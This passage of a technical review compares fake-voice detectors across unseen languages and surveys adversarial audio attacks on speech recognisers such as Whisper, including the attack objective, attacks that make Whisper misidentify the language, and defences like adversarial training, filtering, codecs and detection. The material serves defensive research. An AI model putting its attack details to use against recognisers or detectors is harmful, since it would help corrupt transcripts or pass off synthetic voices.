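Here x is the encoder's output, g is the description of the language and W is the learned mapping. The subtraction should help only if language contributes to the errors. It reduced the average EER in unseen languages by a relative 9% to 17%, so language probably caused some of the errors, though most remained.

Kim and colleagues also found that errors rose with the distance between the training and test languages, as the account based on language cues predicts. But they used the recordings themselves to measure distance, so differences in microphones or speakers could have contributed to it. The subtraction may have removed some of those differences too. Among the encoders compared, two multilingual ones did best, but a third, more compact one did worse than the best English-only encoder.

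*BabelFake* (2026) tested detectors on fake video with sound in five European languages and found that the hardest language depended on the detector and its training data. This suggests that none of the five is simply harder than the rest, since most detectors would then have trouble with the same one. All five have plenty of data, however, so the result may not hold for languages that have less data or are further apart.

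A stronger experiment would record bilingual speakers in both languages on the same phone, then clone their voices in both languages with the same tools. The table gives invented EERs for a detector trained on English fakes made with tool A.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 15% |
| Hausa | 4% | 17% |

In this example, the new language adds two percentage points to the EER and the new tool adds 13. A tester who had only English fakes from tool A and Hausa fakes from tool B would see the EER rise from 2% to 17% and might blame the whole increase on Hausa. The developer would then spend money on Hausa recordings, although examples from tool B, even in English, would probably help much more.

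## Experiments with fake-voice detectors in unseen languages

A fake-voice detector trained only on English and Chinese can work almost as well in dozens of other languages if it has a large pretrained speech encoder and its training included fakes made with the same tools. Without such an encoder, its error rate can rise from under 1% in English to 20% in Hindi. Unfamiliar synthesis tools and recording conditions often reduce accuracy more than an unfamiliar language does, and they also reduce it in English and Chinese.

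### Training on two languages, testing on 46

Huang and colleagues trained two detectors on about 60,000 human and 208,000 fake recordings in English and Chinese. They tested both on about 153,000 human and 726,000 fake recordings in 46 languages. The six synthesis tools that made these fakes had also produced training examples, so most of the languages were new to the detectors but the tools were not.

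The smaller detector, AASIST, has no pretraining and works directly on four seconds of sound:

1. A bank of filters splits the sound wave into frequency bands, and further layers turn the result into a grid with frequency on one axis and time on the other.
2. The network summarises the grid in two ways, as a set of points for the frequency bands and a set of points for the moments in time.
3. It links the points within each set, and then across the two sets, with learned weights. An odd pattern at 5,000 Hz can then count for more if it coincides with a sudden jump in the sound.
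4. A final layer turns the combined information into a score for "real" and a score for "fake".

The larger detector replaces the filters with XLS-R, a speech encoder pretrained on untranscribed speech in 128 languages, and passes its output to AASIST. Training adjusts both parts. The comparison table in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* lists AASIST at 0.3 million parameters and the combination at 318 million, so the larger detector is about a thousand times the size of the smaller one, in addition to the difference in pretraining.

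The table shows the EER after 20 and 50 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Test language | AASIST, 20 epochs | AASIST, 50 epochs | With XLS-R, 20 epochs | With XLS-R, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 0.81% | 0.60% | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Chinese (in training) | 2.14% | 3.48% | 1.38% | 0.29% |
| Spanish | 14.60% | 3.74% | 7.98% | 0.12% |
| French | 22.54% | 9.70% | 12.08% | 0.42% |
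| Hindi | 26.06% | 20.25% | 11.90% | 0.98% |
| Japanese | 9.53% | 8.95% | 5.14% | 0.22% |
| Korean | 4.39% | 3.46% | 2.54% | 0.03% |
| Persian | 9.73% | 8.62% | 4.42% | 0.24% |
| Italian | 6.79% | 5.18% | 3.48% | 0.16% |
| 37 other languages, pooled | 6.03% | 4.93% | 4.64% | 0.23% |

AASIST does worse outside its training languages. After 50 epochs, its equal error rate (EER) in Hindi is 34 times its EER in English. With XLS-R, the largest gap between English and any listed language is less than one percentage point, and Spanish and Korean have lower EERs than English.

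This result required longer training as well as pretraining. After 20 epochs, the detector with XLS-R had an EER of 0.27% in English but about 12% in French and Hindi. After 30 more epochs on the same English and Chinese recordings, the EERs in French and Hindi fell below 1%. A developer who tested only in English could easily have stopped at 20 epochs, because the English EER had almost no room to improve.

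Error rates do not follow the amount of data a language has. French has far more transcribed speech than Persian, but AASIST was slightly worse in French. Spanish and French are related and both well resourced, but AASIST's EER was more than twice as high in French as in Spanish. Huang and colleagues trained each detector only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. AASIST's EER in Chinese, one of its training languages, rose by more than a percentage point between the two checkpoints.

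New synthetic voices probably explain little of the gap, because AASIST's EER on unfamiliar voices was at most 0.64% in the small speaker experiment by Huang and colleagues.

### Why 37 languages look easier than Hindi

AASIST did surprisingly well on the 37 other languages, with a pooled EER of 4.93%, lower than its EER in five of the seven unseen languages reported separately. This result does not show that detectors work well in low-resource languages.

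The 37 languages are smaller only in that SpeechFake contains fewer recordings of them. They probably include some of the world's best-resourced languages, since German, Russian, Portuguese and Arabic are not among the nine main languages.

The fakes in these languages may also come from fewer tools. EdgeTTS covers the most languages, and each of the other five tools covers only some of them. In many of the 37 languages, most or all of the fakes may therefore come from EdgeTTS, which the detectors had already encountered in English and Chinese. Hindi and French fakes could come from more tools, including ones whose fakes are harder to detect. This is a guess, because Huang and colleagues do not list the tools for each language, but it would explain why languages with less data look easier.

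Pooling can also hide a failure in one language. Suppose the 37 languages contribute equally, and the detector's error rate is 50% in one of them, which is the same as guessing, and 3.7% in the other 36. The pooled rate is still about 4.9%. The pooled rate of 0.23% with XLS-R could hide much less, because even if all the errors fell in a single language, the error rate there would be about 8.5%.

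The pooled results also contain a hint of threshold shift. Pooling applies one threshold to all languages. With XLS-R, the pooled EER for the nine main languages was 0.50%, although their separate EERs averaged 0.29% and only Hindi's was above 0.42%. Without any shift, Hindi would have to make up nearly 40% of the recordings to produce 0.50%, assuming the other eight languages contributed equally, but English and Chinese are the largest parts of the dataset. The best threshold therefore probably differs between languages, even for a detector that separates real from fake very well in each.

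### Changing the tools or the human recordings

All the human speech used to train and test detectors in the 46-language experiment came from Common Voice, so a detector could have done well in every language just by recognising how Common Voice recordings sound.

*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* removes part of this advantage. Its detector was also trained on SpeechFake, but on the English and Chinese part, where the human speech comes from LibriTTS, VCTK and two AISHELL corpora. The test recordings in Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Korean came from the 46-language part, where the human speech comes from Common Voice, a source not used in training.

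The detector uses Whisper's encoder unchanged. A small network compresses the encoder's output to several sizes, chosen separately for each recording, and Whisper's decoder produces a single label, genuine or fake. During training, a program adds small disturbances between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, where vocoders leave many of their traces, so that the detector doesn't rely on the most fragile traces.

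Its EERs in the five unseen languages ranged from 3.91% to 5.65%, compared with 0.03% to 0.42% for the detector with XLS-R. The change of recordings may account for much of the difference, but the encoders and training methods also differ.

On In-the-Wild, a collection of English recordings from the internet, the larger version of the new detector had an EER of 3.14% and the smaller version had 4.78%. The 4–6% therefore means that moving to an unseen language with new human recordings was only slightly harder, if at all, than moving to unfamiliar recordings in English.

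The English and Chinese part of SpeechFake contains fakes from 30 open-source tools. The two halves don't use all the tools in the same way, so detectors can also be tested when the tools differ between languages. The table shows how Huang and colleagues' English-trained and Chinese-trained detectors did on each half.

| Trained on | Tested on | AASIST | With XLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 6.17% | 4.58% |
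| English | Chinese | 12.00% | 10.44% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 5.43% | 4.51% |
| Chinese | English | 24.59% | 11.40% |

When detectors trained on English were tested on Chinese, the EER rose by 5.8 or 5.9 points, with or without the pretrained encoder, XLS-R. When they were trained on Chinese and tested on English, XLS-R prevented about two-thirds of the increase. In both directions, the EER with XLS-R was still above 10%, more than ten times its EER in Hindi, although English and Chinese have more data than almost any other language. XLS-R nearly closed the gap between languages when the fake-speech tools and the source of human speech stayed the same, but it helped much less when they changed along with the language.

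### Thirty-eight languages and newer synthesisers

Li and colleagues changed both the language and the speech synthesis tools between training and testing. For SONAR, their 2024 benchmark, they trained 11 detectors on WaveFake, a dataset made by running recordings of one English speaker through six vocoders. They then tested the detectors on MLAAD, which at the time had fakes from 82 text-to-speech models in 38 languages. They also collected samples from eight recent speech synthesisers, most of them in English, and from one sound-effect generator.

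| Detector | Pretraining | Average EER, 38 languages | Average EER, nine newer generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | None | 15.4% | 30.2% |
| Whisper-large | 680,000 hours, many languages | 16.7% | 26.8% |
| Wav2Vec2 | 53,000 hours, English | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| HuBERT | 60,000 hours, English | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| Wav2Vec2-BERT | 4.5 million hours, more than 143 languages | 1.0% | 10.1% |

All five detectors did worse on the newer generators than on the 38 languages. Wav2Vec2-BERT had an equal error rate (EER) of 39.8% on Seed-TTS, a ByteDance system whose samples are in English and Mandarin, and 21.7% on English speech from OpenAI. Its EER was 0.3% or lower in Maltese, Irish and Turkmen.

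Within MLAAD, the detector also did worst on English. Li and colleagues print the EER for English as 2.24%, but accuracy at the same threshold was 77.6%, so the correct figure must be 22.4%, which is also the only figure consistent with their average over the 38 languages. Without English, the average EER falls from 1.0% to 0.4%. The detector was trained on English fakes, yet it was far worse at recognising new ones than fakes in the other 37 languages.

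These results are good evidence that a detector can work in an unseen language. They are weaker evidence for Li and colleagues' view that realism matters more than language, because the languages and the tools did not vary independently. Developers tend to release their best synthesisers in English first, so the Maltese fakes may be easy to detect because the available Maltese voices are poor. If a company releases a convincing Maltese voice, the low error rate could rise.

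Realism also does not explain which synthesiser's voices are hardest to detect. Wav2Vec2-BERT did worst on Seed-TTS, but HuBERT had an EER of only 11.0% there and 43.5% on OpenAI's voices. If difficulty depended only on realism, both detectors should have done worst on the same synthesiser. Li and colleagues did not ask listeners to rate the fakes. *BabelFake* compared human ratings with detectors' results for fake videos with sound, and the fakes that people found most realistic were not reliably the hardest for detectors.

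The 38-language result is also limited because MLAAD consists of fakes, and Li and colleagues do not name the source of the human speech they tested alongside it. If that speech was in English, the EER listed for Swahili does not show how often the detector mistakes human Swahili speech for a fake.

A small amount of extra training data can be enough to adapt a detector to a new synthesiser. Li and colleagues trained Wav2Vec2-BERT further on ten fakes from OpenAI's synthesiser, and its accuracy on that synthesiser rose from 78% to about 97%. The gains for Seed-TTS were smaller, and further training on its fakes made the detectors worse on other datasets. Li and colleagues did not test whether training on ten English fakes from a new synthesiser would also help detectors recognise its fakes in other languages.

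### What multilingual pretraining contributes

The comparison between encoders only partly supports Huang et al. and Li et al., who both credit multilingual pretraining for their best results. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT were pretrained on English audiobooks, yet their average EERs across 38 languages were about half of AASIST's. Whisper was trained on many languages but did slightly worse than AASIST, which had no pretraining.

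Pretraining on large amounts of untranscribed speech therefore seems to help across languages, even when all the speech is English. Wav2Vec2-BERT did much better still, but it learned from about 75 times as many hours of speech as HuBERT, so its advantage could come from the extra hours, the extra languages or both. Kim and colleagues also found that one multilingual encoder did worse than the best English-only one.

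Whisper may have done poorly because it was trained to transcribe, which doesn't require keeping details of the sound that don't affect the words. But the detector in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* also relies on Whisper and reached 4–6% in unseen languages. It was trained on fakes from 30 tools and many voices, whereas Li and colleagues used six vocoders and one voice. Varied training fakes may therefore compensate for a less suitable encoder, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different test recordings.

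None of these experiments compared encoders that differed only in the languages of their pretraining data.

### Are some languages harder than others?

If the sounds of Hindi make AASIST less accurate, the detector should perform poorly on Hindi in any test. Huang et al. and Li et al. tested AASIST on the same seven unseen languages, but used different training data and fakes.

| Language | EER in SpeechFake | EER in MLAAD |
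|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.5% | 16.4% |
| Spanish | 3.7% | 14.0% |
| Italian | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| Persian | 8.6% | 28.7% |
| Japanese | 9.0% | 17.4% |
| French | 9.7% | 16.2% |
| Hindi | 20.3% | 16.2% |

The two rankings hardly agree. Their rank correlation is about 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Hindi was by far the hardest language in SpeechFake but not unusually hard in MLAAD, where Persian was the hardest. It is therefore too early to warn that detectors fail in Hindi. The tools, voices or recordings used for Hindi in SpeechFake are a more likely cause than the language itself.

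Bengali is a better candidate for a difficult language. Seven of the 11 detectors that Li and colleagues tested had an average EER below 20%. Bengali was the hardest of the 38 languages for five of those seven, and the second hardest, after English, for the other two. HuBERT's EER was 27.1% in Bengali, four times its average, and even Wav2Vec2-BERT's was 4.2%. These detectors differ widely in design and pretraining, so something about the Bengali recordings probably causes trouble for all of them. However, they were all tested on the same Bengali fakes, and one unusual synthesiser could produce the same pattern. Testing them on other Bengali fakes would show whether the language or the synthesiser is responsible, and is worth doing because Bengali has well over 200 million speakers.

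*BabelFake* comes closer to a fair comparison between languages. It recruited about 100 people for each of five languages (English, German, Italian, French and Spanish). They all completed the same series of recording tasks at home on their own devices, and the same four voice-cloning tools produced synthetic speech in every language. No language was consistently harder to check than the others.

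That result agrees with the unstable rankings above, but is only indirect evidence about voice detectors, because BabelFake contains videos and the detectors in its main comparison look for mismatches between the sound and the lips. Many of the fake videos also keep the original human voice. The recordings would still suit a voice-only experiment, because the equipment and the tools stay roughly constant while the language changes.

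### New tools at a threshold fixed in advance

The experiments so far report EERs, so the testers chose each threshold knowing the correct answers. The AT-ADD challenge run by Xie and colleagues is more realistic. Teams had to fix their thresholds beforehand, and the test fakes came from 25 tools absent from the training data, along with two sets of fakes replayed through loudspeakers. The organisers also changed the volume, speed or sampling rate of about a fifth of the recordings.

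Their baselines included the same two designs Huang and colleagues used. On the development data, whose fakes came from familiar tools, AASIST scored a macro-F1 of 94.2%, and the version with XLS-R scored 99.7%. On the final test, the scores fell to 60.4% and 76.7%. These figures combine all languages, so they do not measure the effect of language, but they show that a detector can score almost perfectly on fakes from familiar tools and still do much worse on other data.

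Xie and colleagues then analysed the five best systems in the 58 languages that had at least 20 human and 20 fake test recordings. The correlation between a language's score and its number of training and development clips was only 0.21. With 58 languages, a correlation that far from zero would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

The pattern is somewhat clearer when the languages are grouped by number of clips. The five systems had a mean score of 81.7% in the 26 languages with fewer than 100 clips, 82.8% in the 26 languages with 100 to 999, and 86.8% in the six languages with 1,000 or more. The winning system scored only 1.6 points higher in the top group than in the bottom one (91.8% versus 90.2%), while the other four scored between 3.5 and 7.5 points higher.

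The winning team combined three models built on Wav2Vec2-BERT, the encoder that also did best across languages in SONAR. The other four teams all used XLS-R-type encoders. Wav2Vec2-BERT was pretrained on more speech, which may have helped the winning team in languages with few clips, but that team also trained with a wider range of simulated codecs, noise and replay than some rivals did.

Part of the difference between the groups may come from macro-F1 itself, which depends on the mix of human and fake recordings as well as on how well the detector handles each kind. A detector that correctly labels 90% of human recordings and 90% of fakes in two languages can get a different score in each if the mix differs.

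| Test recordings | F1, human | F1, fake | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human, 100 fake | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 human, 200 fake | 62% | 94% | 78% |

The detector is equally accurate in both languages, but its score is 12 points lower in the second row because the 20 wrongly accepted fakes outnumber the 18 correctly accepted human recordings. The whole AT-ADD test set has about six fakes for every human recording. If the ratio is more lopsided in languages with few clips, that could produce a five-point gap without any loss of accuracy. Reporting separate error rates for human speech and for fakes in each language would show whether accuracy actually falls.

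Tools and recording conditions mattered much more than the number of clips. The five systems caught nearly all the fakes from most tools, but on average only 73% of those from BigVGAN, a vocoder first published in 2022. Several newer and more elaborate synthesisers were easier to detect. BigVGAN rebuilds human recordings, so the rhythm, intonation and pronunciation come from a real person, and only the last step, generating the waveform, leaves traces.

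The systems made even larger errors on human recordings. On 3D-Speaker, a collection of Mandarin and other Chinese dialects recorded with various devices at various distances, the second-placed system accepted 80% of the human speech as real. The fifth-placed system accepted only 17%, labelling the rest as fake, even though this language family has more training data than nearly any other.

### The missing combination

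People who use a detector in a low-resource language are usually applying it to an unseen language and new synthesis tools, with a threshold the developer chose long before. The table shows which of these three conditions each voice-only experiment included.

| Experiment | Languages absent from training | New tools | Threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 46 languages | Yes | No | No |
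| Li and colleagues, 38 languages | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, 5 languages | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Xie and colleagues, 58 languages | Scarce, not shown to be absent | Yes | Yes |

AT-ADD comes closest, and its results for the winning system are encouraging. But Xie and colleagues do not report results for the unseen languages separately, and a language with 90 training clips is different from one with none. Adding up the results of the other experiments would not show the combined effect of a new language and a new tool. The detector with XLS-R did less than a point worse on an unseen language when the tools were familiar, and other detectors did at least 20 points worse on a new tool in English. The combined drop could be close to the drop from the new tool alone, or much larger if the new language hides the few traces that the new tool leaves.

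These experiments also provide very little evidence about African and Indigenous languages such as Hausa, Zulu and Quechua. Swahili is the only language from sub-Saharan Africa among the 38 in SONAR, and the source of its human speech is unnamed. None of the 38 is Indigenous to the Americas. The strongest detector did well in Swahili, with an EER of 0.4%, but results for the rest were mixed. AASIST's EER of 12.4% in Swahili was better than its average across languages, while HuBERT's 8.6% was worse than its average.

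Half of the missing test, measuring false alarms, would be easy to run because it requires only human speech. PazaBench already contains almost 200,000 human recordings in 39 African languages. A researcher could run an existing detector on them at its default threshold and count how many it labels fake in each language. Measuring how many fakes the detector misses would take more work, but in languages without text-to-speech software, researchers could create fakes by applying voice conversion to native speakers' speech.

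## Experiments with adversarial audio and its defences

Faint, deliberate changes to a recording caused transcription errors in all ten languages in the attack experiments below. If a recogniser has to detect the language first, that step can also be attacked. Defences often work against older attacks but mostly fail against newer ones. The evidence on defences covers only English, Mandarin, German and Italian, which all have plenty of data.

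### What makes audio adversarial

Let x be a recording, y its correct transcript and f the recogniser. The attacker looks for a disturbance δ that does as much harm as possible without exceeding a size limit ε:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, a number that grows as the recogniser's output moves away from the correct transcript. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead tries to make the recogniser write a particular sentence. Researchers usually give the size of the disturbance as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

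SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

At 0 dB the disturbance is as strong as the speech. At 40 dB it has a hundredth of the speech's amplitude, and few listeners would notice it.

Random noise as quiet as an adversarial disturbance is harmless. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested Whisper's largest version on English audiobooks, where its word error rate (WER) was 1.6%. Random noise as strong as the speech raised the WER to 32.6%, while an adversarial disturbance with a hundredth of the speech's amplitude raised it to 34.1%. Good results in noisy rooms therefore don't show that a recogniser can withstand an attack.

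In most of these experiments, the attacker has full access to the recogniser's internals, as anyone does with an open model like Whisper. Olivier and Raj also altered sound files directly, so their results apply better to an attacker who uploads audio to a platform than to one who speaks to a device in a room.

### Making Whisper guess the wrong language

Olivier and Raj also attacked Whisper's language detector. They took 100 Common Voice recordings in each of seven languages and added disturbances at 45 dB, less than a hundredth of the speech's amplitude. They were trying to make the medium-sized Whisper model identify the speech as English, Tagalog or Serbian.

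| Language spoken | Effect on WER |
|---|---|
| Armenian, Lithuanian | Above 100% |
| Czech, Danish, Indonesian | Up to 75% or more |
| English, Italian | Rise of 16 to 60 percentage points |

In the languages with the least training data, Whisper wrote a mostly meaningless mixture of the spoken language and the one it wrongly detected. Adding the same perturbation to every recording to make Whisper detect Serbian raised the WER by 20 to 40 points across the seven languages.

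The damage was greatest in the languages with the least training data, but that doesn't prove they are easier to attack. Whisper makes more mistakes in these languages even without an attack, so the WER for Armenian and Lithuanian started closer to 100%. The last row of the table gives the rise in WER, while the other two give the WER itself, so the last row can't be compared directly with the others.

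#### Why guessing the language is a weakness

Whisper identifies the language of a recording before it transcribes any words, and the result influences the rest of the transcript. An attacker can therefore spoil the whole transcript by making Whisper identify the wrong language. A recogniser built for a single language has no such step, so the attacker has to interfere with how it recognises the words themselves.

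If the user supplies the language, Whisper skips the detection step that this attack manipulates. Olivier and Raj did not test this defence, and there are two reasons to doubt it would fully work.

Direct attacks on the words would still work on a model that doesn't have to guess the language. At 35 dB, they produced word error rates (WERs) between 53% and 99% in the English-only versions of Whisper, and between 45% and 103% in the multilingual versions.

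The recogniser may also infer the language from the audio, whatever language the user specifies. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) located a small part of the Whisper encoder's output that represents the language. Shifting it towards another language raised the probability that Whisper would select that language by 20 percentage points, and moved the transcript towards it. A random shift had neither effect. The study changed the network's internal values, not the audio. But if a disturbance in the audio could shift the same values, it might degrade the transcript even when the user specifies the right language.

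Supplying the language is also easier for some users than for others. Someone dictating a letter can set it once, but a platform that filters uploads has to find out the language of each one. If it asks the uploader, an attacker can give the wrong answer.

#### Newer recognisers

Some current recognisers, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, still identify the language before transcribing. According to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the larger version of Qwen3-ASR identified the language correctly 97.9% of the time, averaged over four test sets, compared with 94.1% for Whisper large-v3. On FLEURS, one of the four sets, most of Qwen3-ASR's errors came from confusing Malay and Indonesian.

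Those figures are for ordinary speech. Whisper resists random noise but can still be fooled by adversarial audio, so ordinary tests are a poor guide to how well a recogniser withstands attacks. A limited search found no repeat of the seven-language experiment on a recogniser released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the newer models are any harder to fool.

### German and Spanish compared with English

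In *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022) made an early comparison between languages. They attacked German and English versions of DeepSpeech, an older open recogniser, trying to make each output a sentence they had chosen. They succeeded in at least 95% of cases in both languages, so they compared the effort required.

A simple attack succeeded sooner against the German version than the English one, and usually with quieter disturbances. When the attack also hid the disturbance from human ears, neither language was consistently easier to attack. Markert and colleagues suggest that German's regular spelling may play a part. But the German version was trained on about 160 hours of speech, compared with about 1,000 for the English one, and its WER on clean speech was nearly twice as high (15.1% compared with 8.3%).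 The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the recogniser's quality.

*Speech Robust Bench*, by Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), compares English and Spanish within the same multilingual models. The benchmark covers 114 kinds of difficulty, from echo to deliberate attacks. The table shows audiobook results for disturbances computed separately for each recording, averaged over four strengths from 40 dB to 10 dB.

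| Model | English, clean WER | English, rise under attack | Spanish, clean WER | Spanish, rise under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary 1B | 1.7% | 61.7 points | 3.2% | 84.3 points |
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.9% | 43.6 points | 5.8% | 65.0 points |
| Whisper base | 5.9% | 96.7 points | 14.8% | 159.5 points |
| MMS | 15.4% | 44.6 points | 15.7% | 53.8 points |

Errors increased more in Spanish than in English in all four models. This was also true when a single disturbance had to work on every recording, although the increases were much smaller, at about 3 to 8 points in English and 7 to 26 in Spanish.

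Spanish is one of the best-resourced languages, so a gap this large is a reason for concern about languages with less data. But the Spanish clips are also longer, averaging about 15 seconds, compared with about seven for the English ones. Whisper base had a total WER of 174% in Spanish, so it added a lot of text, and a recogniser may be more likely to start looping on a longer clip. The averages also include disturbances at 10 dB, which have about a third of the speech's amplitude and are easy to hear.

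### Error under attack and the rise over clean speech

Shah and colleagues measure robustness by the rise in WER. Olivier and Raj mostly report the WER under attack. The two measures can rank the same recognisers, or the same languages, in opposite orders. Here is an invented example:

| | Clean WER | WER under attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Language B | 40% | 75% | 35 points |

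The attack raises the recogniser's error rate less in language B than in language A, so by that measure the recogniser is more robust in B. But under attack it gets three words in four wrong in B, compared with three in five in A. It also makes more errors in B without an attack, so people who need the transcript are worse off in B either way.

The rise in errors makes B look less affected because the recogniser had fewer correct words to lose there. If none of the errors are extra words, the recogniser starts with 90% of the words right in A and 60% in B. The attack removes 50 of those 90 percentage points in A and 35 of those 60 in B, or 56% and 58% of the correct words. By this third measure, the attack does almost the same damage in both languages.

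This happens with real recognisers too. On Spanish speech, Shah and colleagues compared Whisper large-v2 with a small Spanish-only model built on the wav2vec 2.0 encoder. The totals below are the clean WER plus the rise in WER.

| Attack | Measure | Whisper large-v2 | Spanish-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean WER | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| One disturbance for all recordings | Rise | 13.7 points | 10.0 points |
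| | WER under attack | 19.5% | 35.7% |
| A disturbance for each recording | Rise | 65.0 points | 33.8 points |
| | WER under attack | 70.8% | 59.5% |

Shah and colleagues call the Spanish-only model the most robust to attack in Spanish, and by either measure it is the most robust to disturbances made for each recording. But under the reusable disturbance, which they consider the more realistic threat, the model's transcripts contain nearly twice as many errors as Whisper's.

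The rise in word error rate (WER) is useful to an engineer who wants to know how much harm an attack adds, but the WER under attack matters more to anyone who relies on the transcript. Low-resource languages often start with a high WER, so a paper that reports only the rise can make them look safe.

### How the defences work

**Adversarial training** shows the recogniser attacked recordings during training, together with their correct transcripts. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on clean speech. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst disturbance of a given size:

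minimise over θ: average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the recogniser's adjustable values. This training takes a lot of computation and mainly protects against the kinds of disturbance it uses.

**Cleaning or re-encoding** changes the sound before it reaches the recogniser, to try to destroy the disturbance but keep the speech. Simple versions use a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, or MP3 compression. The method requires no retraining, but it can damage clean speech. Olivier and Raj added random noise to drown out the disturbance. This lowered a small Whisper model's WER under attack from 90% to 36%, but raised its WER on clean English from 3.4% to 9.6%.

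**Detection** flags suspicious recordings without altering the sound. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) relies on a recogniser's tendency to be less certain of its output under attack. At each moment, the recogniser assigns a probability to every possible character or word piece, and the detector measures how widely those probabilities spread and how abruptly they change.

Pizarro and colleagues tested this detector on seven recognisers for English, Mandarin, German and Italian. Given one attacked and one clean recording chosen at random, it rated the attacked one more suspicious about 99% of the time, on average. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it, but only with much louder disturbances. The average signal-to-noise ratio fell from between 15 and 32 dB to between −12 and 4 dB, so the disturbance was often at least as loud as the speech.

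The highest WER on clean speech among the seven recognisers was about 16%, in Italian. At a WER of 40%, a recogniser's output may be almost as uncertain for clean speech as for attacked speech. If so, resetting the threshold for its language to limit false alarms would mean missing more attacks.

### Eight defences in English and Mandarin

Liao and colleagues tested four versions of adversarial training and four cleaning methods on a small Whisper model. They used several older attacks, which add a faint disturbance to the sound, and one of their own, which resynthesises the speech in a slightly altered form. Ten volunteers who transcribed recordings from the new attack got 5.5% of the words wrong, so people could still understand the speech easily.

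The table compares the new attack with projected gradient descent, an older standard attack. English results are WERs and Mandarin results are CERs, so their levels can't be compared.

| Defence | English, older attack | English, new attack | Mandarin, older attack | Mandarin, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 75% | 69% | 72% |
| Adversarial training (4 versions) | 8–10% | 67–71% | 15–17% | 65–67% |
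| Low-pass filter | 16% | 68% | 26% | 72% |
| WaveGuard (audio transformations) | 15% | 57% | 13% | 70% |
| PVP Vote | 46% | 79% | 64% | 75% |

In both English and Mandarin, adversarial training removes most of the damage from the older attack but hardly any from the new one. The cleaning methods also do little against the new attack. These defences are designed to counter a small added disturbance, and the new attack doesn't have that form. A developer who tested only the older attack would greatly overestimate the protection in either language.

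The ranking of the cleaning methods is less stable. Against another older attack, WaveGuard did better than the low-pass filter in English (32% compared with 39%) but worse in Mandarin (59% compared with 52%). An operator who chose between them on the English results would pick the weaker one for Mandarin. The tests used one recogniser and one collection of recordings per language, so the recordings could explain the reversal as easily as the language could.

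The effect of adversarial training on clean speech also seems to depend on language, but the evidence is poor. The training raised the error rate on clean English by about one point and lowered it on clean Mandarin by up to one point. The Mandarin rate probably fell because the defended models trained on the full AISHELL-1 training set, while the undefended model trained only on the smaller development set.

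It is impossible to judge how much the cleaning methods reduce accuracy in Mandarin. With AudioPure, the fourth method, the CER was 28% on clean speech but 6% on speech under one of the attacks, and an attack should not improve a transcript. The results for the low-pass filter and WaveGuard are odd in the same way, but less so.

### Re-encoding speech with a neural codec

A neural audio codec is a network that compresses sound into a short series of codes and then rebuilds the sound from them. Using fewer codes per second loses more fine detail, which may remove the adversarial disturbance but also removes some of the speech.

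In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested three such codecs on English audiobooks. The table shows WERs for a small Whisper model and for wav2vec 2.0, under an attack designed without accounting for the codec.

| Re-encoding | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
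| Opus (used for internet calls) | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

Without an attack or a codec, the WERs were 5.3% and 3.9%, so the neural codecs removed most of the errors the attack had added. MP3 and Opus helped Whisper, but wav2vec 2.0 did worse with them than with no defence. A middle level of compression worked best in many of the tests.

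Prescott and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knows about the codec and plans for it. A common simulation of such an attacker had little success, which made the codecs look very safe, but this was partly because the test was weak. A method better suited to how codecs work did far more damage and largely removed the advantage of middle compression levels.

That lesson probably applies in any language, because it concerns whether the attacker has taken the defence into account. The best compression level may differ between languages, because it depends on how much detail the recogniser can lose before it starts to confuse words. Prescott and colleagues measured it only in English.

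### Could a defence erase another language's sounds?

English speakers pronounce the "p" in "pin" with a puff of air and the "p" in "spin" without one, but no English word depends on the difference. In Hindi, *pal* means "moment" and *phal*, with the puff, means "fruit". Suppose a developer defends against adversarial audio with the strongest compression that leaves English WER unchanged. If the codec blurs the puff of air, English transcripts stay the same, but Hindi transcripts would contain errors even when nobody is attacking, because the two words would sound alike.

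None of the studies above tests this hypothesis. The closest evidence comes from Yanuka and colleagues, who tested two recognisers that transcribe individual speech sounds. The test covered 43 languages absent from the recognisers' training data. Each recogniser treated an unfamiliar language as if it were one of its training languages. The more confidently it did so, the more often it lost sounds that the training language lacks. From the least confident third of recordings to the most confident, the share of those sounds it kept fell by five or six percentage points, while the share of common sounds it kept rose slightly.

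Speech models can therefore replace unfamiliar sounds with familiar ones. A codec may preserve the contrast, because its task is to rebuild the sound closely enough for human listeners. Adversarial training might avoid the problem if it uses recordings in the language it is meant to protect, though a language with five hours of transcribed speech offers little to train on.

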